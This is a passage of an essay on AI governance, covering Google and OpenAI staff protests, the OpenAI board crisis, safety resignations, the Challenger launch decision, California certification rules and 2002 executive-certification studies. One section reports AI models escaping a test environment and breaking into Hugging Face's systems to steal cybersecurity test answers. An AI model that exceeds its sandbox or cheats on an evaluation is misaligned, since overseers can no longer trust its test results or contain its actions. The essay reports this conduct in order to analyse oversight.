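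Staff also had no control over how long the pledge lasted. Google removed it from its website in February 2025, less than seven years after publishing it. Two employees had worried about relying on protest in 2018, when they circulated a letter against another project, a censored search engine for China. They wrote that it was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" to expect individual employees to organise against each new project.

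In April 2026, more than 600 Google employees, many of them at DeepMind, sent Pichai a letter urging him to refuse all classified work, because Google's own staff would not be able to see what the military did with the company's AI models. Google signed an agreement the same day that lets the Pentagon use the models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose".

Google's contract with the Pentagon states that the AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions, and Google agreed to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks the words "not intended for" have no legal force, so the Pentagon could ignore them without breaching the contract. A Google spokesperson called the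 agreement an extension of one from November and said the company still opposed both uses.

The letter eventually gathered about 1,000 signatures, according to a DeepMind researcher interviewed for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Google's leaders did not change their minds. The company wrote in a memo to staff that it "proudly" works with the US military and would keep doing so.

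Alex Turner, a DeepMind scientist, had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement. His *Why I Left Google DeepMind* recounts how senior managers insisted that Google would not give in to the Pentagon. Turner raised the matter with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and drafted limits for government contracts that experts in military and surveillance law had reviewed, but no one evaluated the draft. After Google signed, Hassabis insisted that the company's AI principles "haven't changed". Turner's account, published in July after he resigned, gives only one side, but it suggests that a researcher with a detailed proposal and access to senior people could still fail to get an answer.

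### Why Google's staff lost influence

Current and former employees gave Nolan several explanations. After years of layoffs and cost-cutting, staff have more reason to fear for their jobs, and managers hope that AI will replace some engineers anyway. A former employee who resigned over Project Maven said Google had also learned from that dispute and closed its internal social network and many internal mailing lists, which made it harder for staff to organise. The same person thought technology workers had never organised effectively, because companies had treated them so well that they saw little need to.

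Secrecy made this worse. The DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the Pentagon agreement, because Google never clearly told them it was negotiating or had signed. Staff had to react to leaks in 2026, whereas in 2018 they knew about the earlier contract and had time to oppose its renewal.

Google also had more to lose by agreeing with its staff in 2026 than in 2018. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply-chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months. Google had lost one contract by letting Project Maven lapse, but it might have lost far more by refusing the Pentagon in 2026, so employees would have had to threaten something much worse than they did in 2018.

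The work had changed too. Under Project Maven, the Pentagon needed Google's help with a particular military task, which engineers could refuse to start. In 2026 it wanted access to general-purpose models that Google's staff had already built for everyone, and engineers could not take back the improvements they had made to Gemini. The DeepMind researcher, troubled by this, said the things they had worked to improve might now help to harm people.

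Protest has also become less effective at companies other than Google. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, collected 153 actions by workers at Google and Microsoft that major American newspapers had reported by March 2025. The number of actions peaked in the late 2010s and then fell. Abdalla thinks successes have become rarer partly because companies retaliate more, and partly because some now sign contracts that prevent them from cancelling under pressure from staff. Some of the decline in reported actions may reflect what newspapers chose to cover. But Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, also notes signs of weaker resistance as AI companies take on more military work.

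### OpenAI's staff against its board

The most powerful protest by AI staff so far was over the removal of Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive. When the board removed him on 17 November 2023, it said he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later, most of the company's employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the removal. Within two days of the letter, the board agreed to reinstate Altman.

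The threat was believable because nearly every employee had joined it and Microsoft had offered them all jobs. Signing therefore carried little risk for employees, but the directors could lose almost all their staff. Many employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. They had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and his removal put the sale in doubt.

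This is somewhat encouraging for supporters of technical signatures, because it shows that staff acting together can defeat the most senior people in a company. But the staff defeated the directors whose job was to oversee the chief executive. At the time, a non-profit with a duty to humanity controlled OpenAI, and its board was the only body inside the company that could have held Altman to a safety commitment.

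The directors explained themselves poorly, and many signatories may have sincerely believed that they were protecting OpenAI's mission. Their motives matter less here than their power. If a board kept a promise by blocking the release of a dangerous model, and the delay threatened the value of everyone's shares, the staff could make the board release it by threatening to resign, as OpenAI's staff did. Their power protects a safety commitment only if most of them want the company to keep it, even when that costs them money.

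### Acting across companies

In February 2026, Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Staff at two rivals, Google and OpenAI, tried to support Anthropic's promise by asking their own leaders to refuse as well, in an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided".

The signatories wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and that this would work only if none of them knew where the others stood. A company that expected its rivals to give in would do the same to avoid losing business. A public letter might have changed those expectations by showing that staff at both companies would resist.

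The letter gained signatures quickly, but only a small share of the companies' employees signed it. On the first evening it had more than 160 signatures from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had nearly 200,000 employees, and OpenAI had fewer than 10,000. By March the total was close to 900, less than half of one percent of the two workforces. Most people at Alphabet do not work on AI, so the share among relevant staff was certainly higher, but it was far below the share of OpenAI's employees who had signed in support of Altman.

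When the letter had just over 450 signatures, about half were anonymous, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. The organisers had verified that every signatory was a current employee, so the anonymous signatures still showed how many employees agreed. But managers have less reason to fear losing someone who is afraid to be identified.

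The letter seemed to work at first. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. Then Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed, and within hours OpenAI reached its own agreement, apparently on terms Anthropic had rejected. Employees objected and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got".

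Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. By May, Bullock thought the published part of the contract, unlike Google's, gave some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance, though clauses elsewhere might undermine it. OpenAI said it had also kept full control of its safety systems. These terms are better than Google's, but staff can't take all the credit for them, because customers were leaving at the same time and OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's limits before it signed. The employees who wanted OpenAI to refuse the Pentagon's terms altogether did not get their way.

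In March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind tried a different approach and supported Anthropic in its lawsuit over the "supply-chain risk" label. They filed an amicus brief, which lets outsiders offer a court their arguments, and warned that punishing Anthropic would harm American competitiveness in AI. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was among them, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. They signed in a personal capacity, so the brief committed neither employer to anything. The next month, Google signed the agreement that Turner had asked Dean to help prevent.

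### Resignations

Someone who resigns in protest shows that they are sincere, but gives up their access and their chance to refuse later orders. Abdalla asked a handful of current and former activists at Google and Microsoft to rank kinds of action. They ranked quitting among the riskiest and in the lower half for impact, though they thought leaving in protest was far more effective than leaving quietly.

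People resigned over safety or military work throughout 2026. In February, safety researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week of each other, as Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up*. Google kept its Pentagon contracts after a director left over them in June. The director accused management of having "lost its moral compass", according to Collins (2026) in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*.

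The resignation that attracted the most attention came in early September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, posted online that both companies were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". According to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

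Two of Coxon's former colleagues backed parts of the warning while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Anthropic had mostly escaped such criticism from its own staff.

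Coxon's effect inside the companies is harder to judge. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that chief executives of leading AI companies called for a slowdown over the following days, which drew still more attention to the risks. But the companies had other reasons to worry. OpenAI and Anthropic had both already paused some training to investigate their models' break-ins during tests. OpenAI had nevertheless begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August, less than two weeks before Coxon's posts.

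David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in early October and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should operate as carefully as nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its testing systems and working more with outside testers. It also shelved the launch of a new model that week, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The stated reason was that the model had failed OpenAI's own safety tests, so the people who ran those tests probably did more to delay the launch than Robinson did by resigning.

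One resignation may have led DeepMind to reconsider a clause in its employment contract. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, left in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Liguori urged colleagues in a farewell letter to "stay human". Liguori also published DeepMind's employment contract, which barred researchers for life from disparaging the company. Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that DeepMind is now considering removing that clause from existing contracts. Removing it would make it easier for staff to speak, but the military contracts that Liguori objected to are still in force.

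### When protest works

Research on worker activism helps explain this mixed record. *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024) covers 25 collective actions in the American AI industry between 2010 and 2020. It divides the handling of a harm into three stages: somebody identifies it, the company decides what to do, and people respond to the decision. Workers often identify the harm, but managers usually control the decision. Workers protest when they disagree with the decision and have no other way to change it.

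Managers are most likely to give way when a harm threatens the company's reputation enough to put its profits at risk. Belfield argues that bad publicity hurts Google, which depends on the public, more than a company like Palantir, which sells mainly to a few large clients. Staff can therefore gain a lot by attracting press coverage. In 2020, Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel a contract with the Seattle police. Microsoft ignored the request but restricted its facial recognition software the following month, while protests against police violence were in the news across the country.

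Scarce skills, which Belfield also stresses, make threats to leave more credible. The usual weakness is poor organisation, since few technology workers belong to unions and confidentiality agreements stop many from speaking even after they leave. The "Right to Warn" signatories also complained about these agreements. In 2020 the AI community was still small enough that many members knew one another from conferences. Belfield warned that it might become less united as it grew, and that a larger supply of trained people would weaken workers' bargaining position.

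Timing also matters. Experts have the most influence before a policy is fixed, according to research that Belfield applies to AI. Google's staff protested against Project Maven before the company had decided whether to renew it. OpenAI's board had already removed Altman, but it had not settled on a permanent successor and could reverse its decision in a day. By contrast, Google signed the 2026 agreement on the day it received the letter, and cancelling a signed contract would have been much harder than refusing to negotiate one.

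These conclusions rest on protests that newspapers reported and leave out complaints that managers settled quietly, so they may understate how effective staff are. The protests also provide little evidence about the promises in safety frameworks. Ten of the 25 actions that Nedzhvetskaya and Tan studied were against specific contracts. A contract has a customer, a signing date and usually a name, so thousands of people can object to the same thing at once. A company can break a promise about testing or resources much more gradually. OpenAI's Superalignment team received too few chips for months, and the rest of the staff had no obvious reason to protest on any particular day.

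### If AI does more of the engineering

Staff have power mainly because companies cannot manage without them, and that power may weaken as AI systems take over more engineering work. Thaa, in *Tech Workers Against Big Tech?*, argues from field research that AI threatens the bargaining power of technology workers in general. The Google DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said that automation was already reducing staff numbers across the industry and making protests like the one in 2018 harder to organize.

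Suppose a company needs 100 engineers to finish a model, and 30 refuse to work because the company has broken a safety commitment. The company has to negotiate if nobody can replace them, but if AI can do their work, the company can carry on and the other 70 have less reason to join the refusal.

If the company eventually needs only ten engineers, however, each of them may be very hard to replace. Ten people can also agree on a joint refusal more easily than a hundred. DeepMind's researchers may already be this hard to replace. Steinhorn, who writes for a pro-union outlet, reports that DeepMind has had no layoffs for years because it worries so much about losing researchers. But a company can pay ten people extremely well and choose them partly for their loyalty, so they may be less willing to use their power.

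On 12 November 2026, two British unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that handles disputes between employers and unions, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot on union recognition at Google DeepMind. About 1,000 employees would qualify for membership according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), or 1,200 according to Steinhorn. Steinhorn also quotes employees who want to organise before managers can claim that AI has made them replaceable.

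The organisers want staff to have the right to refuse certain projects for ethical reasons, including technology that lets armies automate killing. DeepMind argues that a union may legally bargain over matters such as hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts staff work on. It also says it respects employees' right to decide whether to join a union and has acted in good faith. If the union won this right, an engineer could refuse such work without having to persuade hundreds of colleagues to resign. The protection would be similar to what Sharma hopes to get from licensing, but it would apply at only one company and only to people who chose to use it.

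If the law required a signature from technical staff, their power to hold a company to its promise would depend less on their labour being scarce. If a company could not release a model until a named tester had signed for the results, it would need that person's consent even if AI had run every test. The company could try to appoint a more obedient tester, so the law would also have to protect the tester's job and set a standard for who could hold it.

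## Who knows enough to sign

A signature from a tester or a chief executive is useful only if the signer knows whether the statement is true. To sign a safety commitment honestly, a person has to know what it requires and whether anyone can do it. To certify later that the company has kept it, the person also has to know what the company did.

Signers may also interpret a commitment's wording differently. The policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 set a threshold at the point where AI doubles the rate of progress in AI. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling how fast AI systems improve or doubling how much researchers get done. These can differ a lot, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same number of chips. Anthropic explained in April that it meant the speed at which AI systems improve, but for the five weeks before that, an executive and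 a researcher could have signed the policy with different interpretations of the threshold.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, also set a requirement that its staff could not meet. Tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in scale away from danger. A year later, Anthropic reported that it could not make such predictions confidently with its techniques. It also found that some tests had left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. Leaving these out can make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic thought the resulting risk was low and disclosed the gaps in an internal report, but an executive who had read only the scores would not have known about them.

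### The night before the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster motors, had warned the evening before that the rings might fail in the cold. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* gives an hour-by-hour account of what happened to their warning.

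Forecasters expected 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. On the coldest previous launch, when the rings were at about 53°F (12°C), soot had got past the first ring in two joints. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, said that sealing a joint with a cold ring was like "trying to shove a brick into a crack versus a sponge". In a conference call with NASA, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Bob Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F.

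NASA's George Hardy said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the company's advice. Larry Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected to a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch. The engineers' evidence had a weakness, because soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F (24°C), and Boisjoly admitted that he could not quantify the danger.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they realised nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend the launch.

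NASA wanted a signed, written launch recommendation. Allan McDonald, who directed Thiokol's work on the shuttle's booster motors, was at the launch site and expected to sign it. He refused, and later told the Rogers Commission that the recommendation should come from the people who "understood the problem the best" and had all the data. His supervisor, Joe Kilminster, signed it in Utah and faxed it shortly before midnight. Earlier that evening, Kilminster had told NASA that he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice.

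McDonald testified that he had chosen not to sign and that nobody had overruled him. He was a manager as well as an engineer, and was responsible for costs, schedules and technical performance. Mulloy said it would have been unusual for McDonald to sign, because Kilminster signed all the flight readiness documents. If so, signing was already a vice president's job and was not passed up the hierarchy that night.

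Kilminster's signature made the disagreement harder to see. William Lucas, the director of the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, learned at about 5 a.m. that some people at Thiokol had first advised against launching. He did not tell the officials in charge of the launch. When the commission asked why, he said he had seen a document signed by Kilminster indicating that the cold would not matter much. He also said he would have objected if he had known that almost all the engineers were against the launch.

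NASA already had something like the sub-certifications that finance departments use. Contractors certified their own parts of the shuttle in writing, and managers at each level above them endorsed the certifications. Kilminster had signed such a certificate on 9 January, and he and Mulloy had signed another on 15 January. The trouble with the O-rings did not appear in either certificate or anywhere else in several inches of readiness paperwork.

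If NASA had also required a signature from Boisjoly or Thompson, Thiokol would have had trouble getting one that night. The managers might have pressured them, but persuading two engineers to sign a statement they believed was false would have been much harder than leaving them out, and NASA would probably have noticed a missing signature.

### How a warning gets lost

The launch director and three other senior officials told the commission they had not known about Thiokol's objections. A serious problem with the boosters would normally have gone from Mulloy to his manager, Stanley Reinartz, then to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, and then to Jesse Moore, NASA's head of space flight. Reinartz took part in the conference call and decided not to tell Aldrich about it.

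A simple calculation shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a tester at an AI company finds a serious problem, and the warning has to go through four managers to reach the chief executive. If each manager passes it on with probability 0.8, the chance that it arrives is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

Although each manager is fairly conscientious, the chief executive hears about only 41% of the warnings, and so signs the commitments without knowing about the rest. Each manager would have to pass on about 95% of the warnings for 80% to reach the chief executive.

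The calculation assumes that all four managers are equally likely to pass on a warning, that they decide independently, that the warning has only one route to the top, and that it arrives complete or not at all. If the managers tend to agree about which warnings matter, more than 41% will get through, and if they always agree, 80% will. But managers soften bad news, which gives the next manager less reason to pass it on. If the probability of passing on a warning is 0.8 for the first manager, then 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 for the others, only 17% of warnings arrive.

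A direct reporting line removes managers from the route. If the tester can go to a head of safety who reports to the chief executive, only one person can stop the warning, and its chance of arriving rises to 80%. If the tester uses both routes and they fail independently, the chance is 1 − (0.59 × 0.2), or about 88%. But managers also filter out mistaken warnings, and a chief executive who receives forty warnings a week may stop reading them carefully.

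The person who is worried also has to be able to use the direct line. At about 11.30 p.m. on the night before the Challenger launch, Mulloy and Reinartz spoke to Aldrich by phone. They discussed a storm that was driving the booster recovery ships back towards shore and, briefly, the ice on the launch pad. They did not mention the O-rings, because Mulloy thought that question was settled. McDonald walked in with the fax during the call and assumed they had already discussed the O-rings.

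Anthropic has given its staff more routes for reporting breaches of its safety policy. Under rules it introduced internally in February 2026, they can also ask informally whether something might be a violation. This should help a tester who has doubts but is not ready to accuse anyone.

More routes for warnings will not help if the people who hear them disagree. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to accept damage to the O-rings as normal because shuttles kept returning safely. Mulloy heard the engineers' whole case and was not convinced, and Aldrich might not have been either if he had heard it only from Mulloy.

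### California's knowledge requirement

California now requires some executives to know enough about what they sign. Its new privacy regulations require certain businesses to assess the risks of how they use personal data, and many must also have regular cybersecurity audits. An executive has to certify to the state that this work took place.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the person who certifies an audit must be a member of the executive management team who is directly responsible for complying with the audit rules, knows enough about the audit to give accurate information, and has authority to submit the certification. The rule for risk assessments, as copied in myctrl.tools' *7157(c)(2)*, similarly requires "sufficient knowledge of the business's risk assessment to provide accurate information". In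 both cases the executive signs under penalty of perjury. The executive who certifies an audit also declares that the business has not tried to influence the auditor's decisions.

The November 2024 draft required a board member to sign a certification about the audit. The agency dropped this requirement in May 2025, so someone closer to the work now signs. The change was probably realistic. In a Deloitte survey of directors and executives in early 2025, 66% said their boards had limited or no knowledge or experience of AI, down from 79% in the previous survey. Most of the respondents' companies do not develop advanced AI, so the figure is a poor guide to the boards of OpenAI or Anthropic.

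Some lawyers think most executives don't know enough either. Kelley Kronenberg's *Executives to Face Perjury Charges for Company Data Practices* argues that assessing AI systems accurately takes "deep technical knowledge that most executives don't possess". It adds that the people who built the systems often cannot fully explain them. The firm sells advice on these rules, so it has a reason to alarm executives, but the problem it describes is real.

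The signatory may need less knowledge than the firm suggests, though. Much of what a business submits about its risk assessments is factual, such as how many it carried out and which kinds of personal data they covered. An executive can check this without understanding how a neural network works. An executive who certifies an audit confirms that it took place and does not guarantee that the company's systems are secure.

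Kelley Kronenberg also warns that executives could commit perjury through mere negligence. This seems overstated, since perjury generally requires a person to know that a statement is false. But if a signer states something without qualification and does not know it to be true, California's penal code treats the statement like one the signer knows to be false. An executive who signs without checking therefore takes a risk even if the statement turns out to be mostly right.

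The rules also make it easier to find the people who did know. A company's risk assessment report must identify the people who provided information for it, except lawyers giving legal advice. It must also identify those who reviewed or approved it, including someone with a say in whether the company goes ahead. AI companies could do the same in their own reports on dangerous capabilities, which would at least show whose knowledge the executives had relied on.

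It is too early to judge whether the knowledge requirement works, because nobody has yet had to prove to the state what "sufficient knowledge" means. According to Hengesbaugh and Messerschmidt's *Now it's personal*, the rules apply in phases from January 2026, and the first filings are due by 1 April 2028. Alston & Bird (2026), another law firm, has advised companies to choose their signatories in advance and make sure those people know enough.

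### Two disputed thresholds

Even an AI company's experts sometimes cannot tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached a threshold called AI R&D-4, roughly the ability to do all the work of a junior AI researcher. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

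The announcement called this "our determination" and named nobody. Under the policy at the time, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, using evidence from technical staff. Outsiders could not tell from the announcement whether the people who had tested the model agreed.

Anthropic partly worked around the uncertainty. Its policy required a detailed account of the dangers from misaligned models only after a model had crossed the threshold, but the company had already promised a report on sabotage risks for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 the same day. The threshold decision therefore mattered less, because the company had done some of the extra work anyway. An executive who cannot honestly sign that a model is below a threshold may still be able to sign that the company has taken certain precautions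 in case it is above.

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Its new threshold for AI research concerned the speed of progress instead, so the company no longer had to decide whether its next models had crossed the old one. In June it published research arguing that Claude was already writing most of the new code in the company's codebase. This does not prove that the February decision was wrong, because a researcher's job involves much more than writing code, but it helps explain why the decision was difficult.

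OpenAI faced a similar question after two of its models escaped from a test environment in July 2026. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside safety experts thought the incident might have crossed OpenAI's "critical" threshold. At the end of July, OpenAI had not confirmed whether the threshold had been crossed.

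The answer depends partly on how one reads OpenAI's definition. A model is critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems. It also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets. OpenAI's models had found a previously unknown vulnerability, then used stolen credentials and further exploits. An expert could reasonably call this a new attack on a well-defended target, or say that one break-in does not show what a model can do to many systems. The outside experts had no access to the more capable of the two models, which OpenAI had not released. OpenAI's staff had access, but the company had a strong interest in the answer.

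OpenAI responded that the more capable model was a research prototype it had never intended to release, and that it had deactivated the model and restricted access. This did not settle the question, because the critical threshold also applies during development. Like Anthropic's statement, OpenAI's used "we" and named no one. Under OpenAI's framework, the decision belonged to the chief executive or a delegate. Even with full access to its later Astra model, the company could say only that the model may have reached the critical threshold.

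### What engineers cannot see

Technical staff often understand one part of a system very well and know little about the rest. McDonald told the Rogers Commission that he had not worked on the original tests that qualified the booster motor for flight. He learned only after the accident that a NASA specification required the whole shuttle to be able to launch at temperatures from 31°F to 99°F. The night before the Challenger launch, he had also warned about ice on the launch pad and rough seas in the recovery area, though he admitted he was no expert on either. NASA's managers told him these were not his problem.

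A company-wide promise covers even more. The law firm Ogletree Deakins says a good privacy assessment under California's rules needs people from security, data, product, personnel and purchasing, among others. No engineer or executive knows everything those departments know, but an executive can order each department to answer questions.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how much a single team can miss. According to Nolan, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own tests. An OpenAI tester who signed a statement in those days that the models had stayed inside the test environment would have been wrong, perhaps with no reason to suspect it. To discover the error, someone had to connect OpenAI's tests with an attack on another company's systems.

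Promising that a system is safe takes broader knowledge than objecting to it. Boisjoly had good reason to oppose the launch without understanding the whole shuttle, because one failed joint could destroy the shuttle. A security engineer who finds model weights on an unprotected server knows that the company has broken its promise to guard them. To sign a statement that the company has kept its promise, the engineer would need reliable reports about every server where the weights are stored.

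## Whose signature outsiders believe

Outsiders can rarely inspect a company's models or test records, so they judge a safety commitment partly by who signed it. A signature should persuade them only if sincere people are clearly more likely to sign than insincere ones.

### Easy promises and expensive ones

Suppose a regulator thinks an AI company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere about a promise, and the company then signs it. If 90% of sincere companies would have signed, and 80% of insincere ones, the chance that this company is sincere becomes:

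0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

The regulator has learned almost nothing, because nearly every company signs. With a more demanding promise, perhaps only 60% of sincere companies and 10% of insincere ones would sign. The chance is then:

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 86%

How much the regulator already trusted the company also matters. A critic who saw only a 10% chance that the company was sincere would raise that to 40% after the more demanding signature, and might still reasonably distrust the company.

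A refusal to sign an easy promise can be more informative than a signature. In the first example, 10% of sincere companies and 20% of insincere ones refuse, so a refusal lowers the chance that a company is sincere from 50% to 33%. By this reasoning, outsiders may have learned more about Meta from its refusal to sign the EU code than they learned about most signatories from their signatures. But companies also refuse for reasons other than insincerity, such as disagreeing with the text.

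An insincere company won't sign a promise if the penalty it expects to pay for breaking it is larger than what it gains by signing. Suppose signing is worth $10 million in goodwill, and the company must pay $100 million if it releases a model before finishing its tests. A sincere company sees a 2% chance that it will break the promise, so it expects to lose $2 million and signs. An insincere company sees a 70% chance, so it expects to lose $70 million and doesn't sign. Both companies would sign if the penalty were below about $14 million, and neither would if it were above $500 million.

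This is a costly signal, an act that people believe because someone insincere would lose too much by copying it. The sincere company will probably never pay the $100 million, but it has to accept a risk that would be much worse for a company planning to cheat.

### What signing costs an executive or an employee

A chief executive gives up little when signing a voluntary promise, and may gain good publicity and friendlier officials. If the company later breaks the promise and somebody notices, the executive may still lose only some reputation, as with the White House commitments. Executives take a much larger personal risk when they sign under penalty of perjury.

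An employee who signs a letter gets less publicity and may risk a promotion or a job. The risk depends heavily on whether the employer likes the letter. Anonymous signatures give a rough idea of how risky employees think signing is. Four of the five current employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter withheld their names, as did about half of the early signatories of "We Will Not Be Divided". For "Pacing the Frontier", which two of the main employers endorsed, the share was about a quarter.

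These letters differed in many other ways, but the order is what one would expect if staff feel safer signing what their employer supports. A safe signature is weaker evidence of conviction, so outsiders can infer less from it about what the employee would do under pressure.

### Swearing to the accounts in 2002

Finance offers a rare test of whether outsiders value an executive's signature. On 27 June 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate or explain under oath why they could not. Most had until 14 August. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act soon extended certification to all listed companies. Researchers later checked whether share prices moved when executives at the 947 companies signed.

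Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found that they did not. Their paper, *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, covers the 688 companies with the August deadline and calls certification a "non-event" for companies that certified and those that failed to. Haslem's explanation in Yeager's *FSU researcher* was that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad".

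More than 95% of the companies certified on time, and all the others were bankrupt or had well-publicised accounting problems. So investors could learn little from a signature that almost every company gave, or from a missing one at a company they already distrusted.

Banks may have been different. Hirtle (2003), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, studied 40 companies that own banks, all of whose CEOs certified their financial statements. Certification raised the companies' share prices by about 0.85% to 1%, after allowing for general movements in bank shares. For a bank worth $10 billion, that would be $85 million to $100 million.

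Most of the effect came early. The first two banks to certify, North Fork and Hibernia, gained more than 2% on 31 July. Banks that had not yet certified also rose that day, by about 0.45% to 0.75%, apparently because investors expected them to follow. The 25 next-largest bank companies, which the order did not cover, showed no significant gain, so general good news about banking probably doesn't explain the rise.

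Hirtle argues that investors valued the signatures because banks are hard to assess from outside. A bank can change its trading positions quickly, and outsiders know little about the quality of its loans. The gains tended to be larger at banks with more of these assets. But the sample was small, and the result depends on adding the gains of 31 July to those on each bank's own certification day. On the certification days alone, the average gain was 0.2% to 0.3%, which was not statistically significant.

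Griffin (2003) and David Lont studied 645 of the companies with the August deadline and measured how far each share price moved, whether up or down. Prices moved more than usual around the SEC's order, the passage of Sarbanes-Oxley, the proposal to extend certification to every listed company, and the 14 August deadline. Griffin told the SEC that investors seemed uncertain, and possibly confused, about what certification would cost. Investors had therefore noticed the new requirement, but this does not mean they trusted the accounts more.

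Griffin and Lont also criticised Bhattacharya and colleagues' method. It compared each day's price movement with an average that included the days under study, which makes an unusual day look more normal. It did not account for companies that announced their earnings on the same dates. It also treated late filers as a separate group, although most would eventually file.

These differences explain much of the disagreement. A rise at one company and a fall at another cancel out in an average return, but both count as movement in Griffin and Lont's measure. A benefit at 40 banks can also disappear in an average that includes several hundred companies investors already understood. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) is harder to reconcile with the "non-event" because it reports positive average returns for companies whose executives certified, though the choice of companies and methods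 probably matters there too.

Investors may also find the same sworn statement more credible from some executives than from others. Zhang and Wiersema (2009), in *Stock market reaction to CEO certification*, argue that a chief executive's background signals to investors how credible the certification is.

AI companies are probably more like banks than like the average company of 2002, since outsiders know little about their unreleased models. That is some reason to think a sworn statement from an AI executive could be informative. But the bank executives swore to accounts that auditors had checked and regulators could examine. A voluntary promise about future safety involves no oath, audit or regulator, so the banks' share prices are poor evidence of its value.

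### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest recent AI letter listed staff and executives together. *Pacing the Frontier* (28 July 2026) warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that work. It does not ask anyone to slow down now, and its signatories do not commit to any action themselves.

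The list had 1,134 signatures, 867 named and 267 anonymous, when the GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy that evening (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

| Employer | Signatures | Anonymous | Anonymous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% |
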